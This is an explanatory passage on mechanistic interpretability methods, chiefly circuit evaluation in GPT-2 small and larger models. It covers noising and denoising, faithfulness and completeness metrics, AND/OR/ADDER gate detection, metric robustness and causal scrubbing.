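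Larger sets have a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Suppose A, B and C all feed an OR gate. Noising any one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and every pairwise cross-interaction is zero. Noising all three removes the output, so the whole effect is a three-way cross-interaction of +1. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million of these terms, too many to measure separately, so experimenters usually patch a whole set and measure the total effect.

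### Noising the circuit or everything else

Noising a single component tests whether it is necessary, but researchers also use noising to test whether a circuit is sufficient. The difference lies in what they corrupt:

- **Noising everything outside the circuit** tests whether the circuit is sufficient. If the behaviour survives, the circuit can produce it without clean activations elsewhere.
- **Noising the circuit itself** tests whether the circuit is necessary. If the behaviour survives, something outside the circuit can also produce it.

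The first test resembles denoising the circuit in a corrupted run, since only the circuit is clean in both cases. But the first test is harder to pass, because the circuit's components have to recompute their outputs from the inputs they receive, whereas denoising inserts activations saved from a clean run. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising neuron L1N42 was enough to restore "Prize". If the experimenter instead noises everything except that neuron, including the embeddings, the neuron receives two random words and doesn't activate.

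### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average logit difference when every head outside the set S takes its average output over ABC sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Because F averages over prompts before the subtraction, errors on individual prompts can cancel. A circuit whose logit difference was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would have a gap of zero.

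**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the experimenter damages both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, this score should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only the first would be perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole first subcircuit, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still succeeds using the second.

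**Minimality** requires every component v in the circuit to matter in at least one setting. For some subset K that doesn't include v, this score should be large:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing K first can reveal the effects of redundant components. In the IOI circuit, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

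The circuit did less well on completeness. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every subset, so they tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for the highest incompleteness score. Random subsets and whole groups gave low scores, but the greedy search found a set that scored 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret.

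Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looks at least as good as the full circuit. But it was much less complete than the full circuit when they removed random subsets or whole groups of components, although the greedy search found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

### Why removing more heads can do less damage

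Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both kinds of noising test on the IOI circuit. They replaced each head's output at every position with its output on a matched ABC prompt and averaged the results over 1,000 pairs.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| the 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The two groups' separate effects sum to 6.19, and adding their cross-interaction of −2.52 gives the joint effect, apart from rounding.

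Only attention heads move information between positions, and the clean and ABC prompts end with the same word. So when all 144 heads have their ABC outputs, the final position has the same residual stream as in the ABC run, and the model gives the same output there. The figure of 3.68 is therefore the whole gap in average logit difference between the clean and ABC runs, and the average for the ABC run should be close to zero.

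When the experimenter noises only the circuit, the other 118 heads still process the clean prompt. The logit difference then falls about 1.08 below its level on the ABC prompt, so the model favours "John", the wrong name. Noising the other heads as well removes this effect. When the circuit is intact, those same heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. This may be because "John" appears twice in the clean prompt, so heads that simply promote names from the context would favour it unless the circuit counteracts them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

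We can measure a circuit's necessity by dividing the damage from removing it by the gap between the runs. The IOI circuit scores 129% on this measure. The excess over 100% reflects what the remaining heads do without the circuit, so a higher score isn't always evidence of a more complete circuit.

### Finding AND, OR and ADDER gates

Searches that use only noising tend to miss redundant parts of a circuit and so return an incomplete one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching with both noising and denoising. It classifies the edges into a component as inputs to one of three kinds of gate. AND and OR gates work as before, and an ADDER gate sums independent contributions from its inputs.

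| Gate | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all | at most one | all | one |
| OR | at most one | all | one | all |
| ADDER | all | all | all | all |

A circuit is "complete" here if removing it from the model breaks the behaviour, which is a simpler definition than the IOI study's. The circuit needs to include only one edge of an AND gate, because cutting that edge disables the gate, but it has to include every edge of an OR gate, because any edge left in the model would keep the gate working.

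The table also lets us label edges by gate type. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues added denoising to three existing search methods. In ACDC, they summed each edge's noising and denoising effects before deciding whether to remove it. In edge attribution patching, they summed the two gradient estimates. EdgePruning uses gradient descent to learn a mask that determines which edges to keep, so they learned one mask for noising and one for denoising, then averaged them.

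They tested the combined methods on GPT-2 small with IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. At equal sizes, removing a combined circuit did noticeably more damage than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The improvement was largest for edge attribution patching. This method tests each edge while all the others are intact, so it misses OR gates entirely when it uses only noising.

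The combined circuits were also more consistent across random seeds. Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated each search with 30 seeds and counted how many edges differed between the resulting circuits. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 90 edges with EdgePruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with edge attribution patching. This fits the account of OR gates, because with noising alone, ACDC's choice among interchangeable edges depends on the order of its tests, and EdgePruning's depends on the starting values of its mask.

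The combined circuits were more faithful than those from denoising but only about as faithful as those from noising, except with edge attribution patching, where they were clearly more faithful than both. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage over existing circuits. But a circuit can be faithful with only one edge of each OR gate, so we wouldn't expect finding the others to improve faithfulness.

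To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, and removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit the known roles of the IOI heads. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, such as the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads that feed an Induction head. OR gates usually combined heads with the same function, such as several Induction heads that feed an S-Inhibition head.

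The labels still depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the same number of edges in both directions. This gave acceptable results in their tests, but they treat it as an assumption.

Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. If two AND gates feed an OR gate, testing edges one at a time still shows no effect in either direction, so adding the two results doesn't help.

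### Gates and conflicts in fine-tuned models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same separation of gates in *Navigating by Old Maps* to study fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Some training methods first find the circuit for a task and then update only that circuit, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. They examine whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to which parts should change.

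One of its measures is the number of conflicts between the circuits for two tasks. Counting shared components would exaggerate the conflict. Suppose the first task can use either edge 1 or edge 2, and the second requires the model to drop edge 1. The circuits overlap without conflicting, because the first task can use edge 2. The study therefore converts the gates into logical statements and uses a solver to find the smallest set of statements that can't all be true.

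In one experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. Updating only 800 components from the arithmetic circuit gave higher accuracy and fewer conflicts than updating the whole model. But updating 800 random components, with the same balance of attention and MLP components, worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer components rather than from choosing the ones in the circuit.

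The researchers attribute this to changes in the circuit during training. As evidence, they trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained version, and used that circuit to choose which components of the original model to update. This gave substantially better accuracy on both tasks.

The accuracy results are more convincing than the conflict counts. To write the gates as logical statements, the study treats each ADDER gate as an OR gate in one circuit and as an AND gate in the other. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output in GPT-2 small, so this simplification could change the counts considerably.

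### How much circuit scores depend on the method

A circuit's score depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recalculated the faithfulness of the IOI circuit with several methods. The score changed when the researchers ablated edges instead of whole components. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If the circuit's discoverers had seen such scores, they might have included different parts.

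The score also rose with the number of ABC sentences used for the mean, possibly because an output from one ABC sentence still carries information about that sentence's names, which averaging over many sentences blurs. This would also explain why resampling gives lower scores.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results show a similar difference. Resample-ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference by 1.44, so the circuit kept only about 60% of it, compared with 87% in the original mean-ablation test. Their test was easier to pass in one respect, because it left the circuit's heads intact at every position, while the original test left each head intact only at the positions where it was supposed to act.

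The choice of method can also change which circuit a search finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the search ablated edges and combined scores across prompts reduced the similarity to 0.086 on the greater-than task. Two circuits of the same size with that similarity share about 16% of their edges. On IOI, two variants of edge attribution patching had a similarity of 0.071. The paper concludes that the variants don't converge on one circuit.

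If a model has many OR gates, two searches could find different edges that do the same job, so a low overlap doesn't show that both circuits are wrong. Still, treating an edge as essential just because one search found it is risky when the overlap is low.

Sampling adds further variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three sources:

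- **New prompts from the same distribution** can produce a different circuit. Their search method, CEAP, substantially reduces this variation.
- **Rephrased prompts** can also produce a different circuit. They attribute this to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different sentence templates. A better search method wouldn't remove this kind of variation.
- **Individual prompts** can have very different faithfulness scores for the same circuit. They consider this mostly harmless, because extremely poor scores often result from how the score is defined.

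Any score that divides by the gap between clean and corrupted runs can produce extreme values when that gap is small. An error of 0.5 logits is 10% of a gap of 5 but 500% of a gap of 0.1. Reporting the unscaled errors alongside the normalised ones makes these cases easy to recognise.

Variation between templates is a more serious problem for claims about a whole task. A circuit that is faithful on one template may correctly describe how the model handles that template but not how it handles the same task worded differently.

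### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components a behaviour needs, but not what those components compute. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues use a stricter test, causal scrubbing, to check hypotheses about what information is present in each part of a model and how the model combines it. The experimenter replaces each component's activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take activations from any input. If the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour should survive all these replacements at once.

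For example, suppose someone claims that the S-Inhibition heads transmit only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence that has different names in the same pattern should then preserve the logit difference. Wang and colleagues tried this with random names and found that the logit difference clearly dropped, so the claim is incomplete. An ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the error because it leaves these heads intact.

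Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis is correct, because a vague hypothesis permits few replacements. For example, the claim that every activation in the model matters in full detail permits no replacements, so it always passes without explaining anything.
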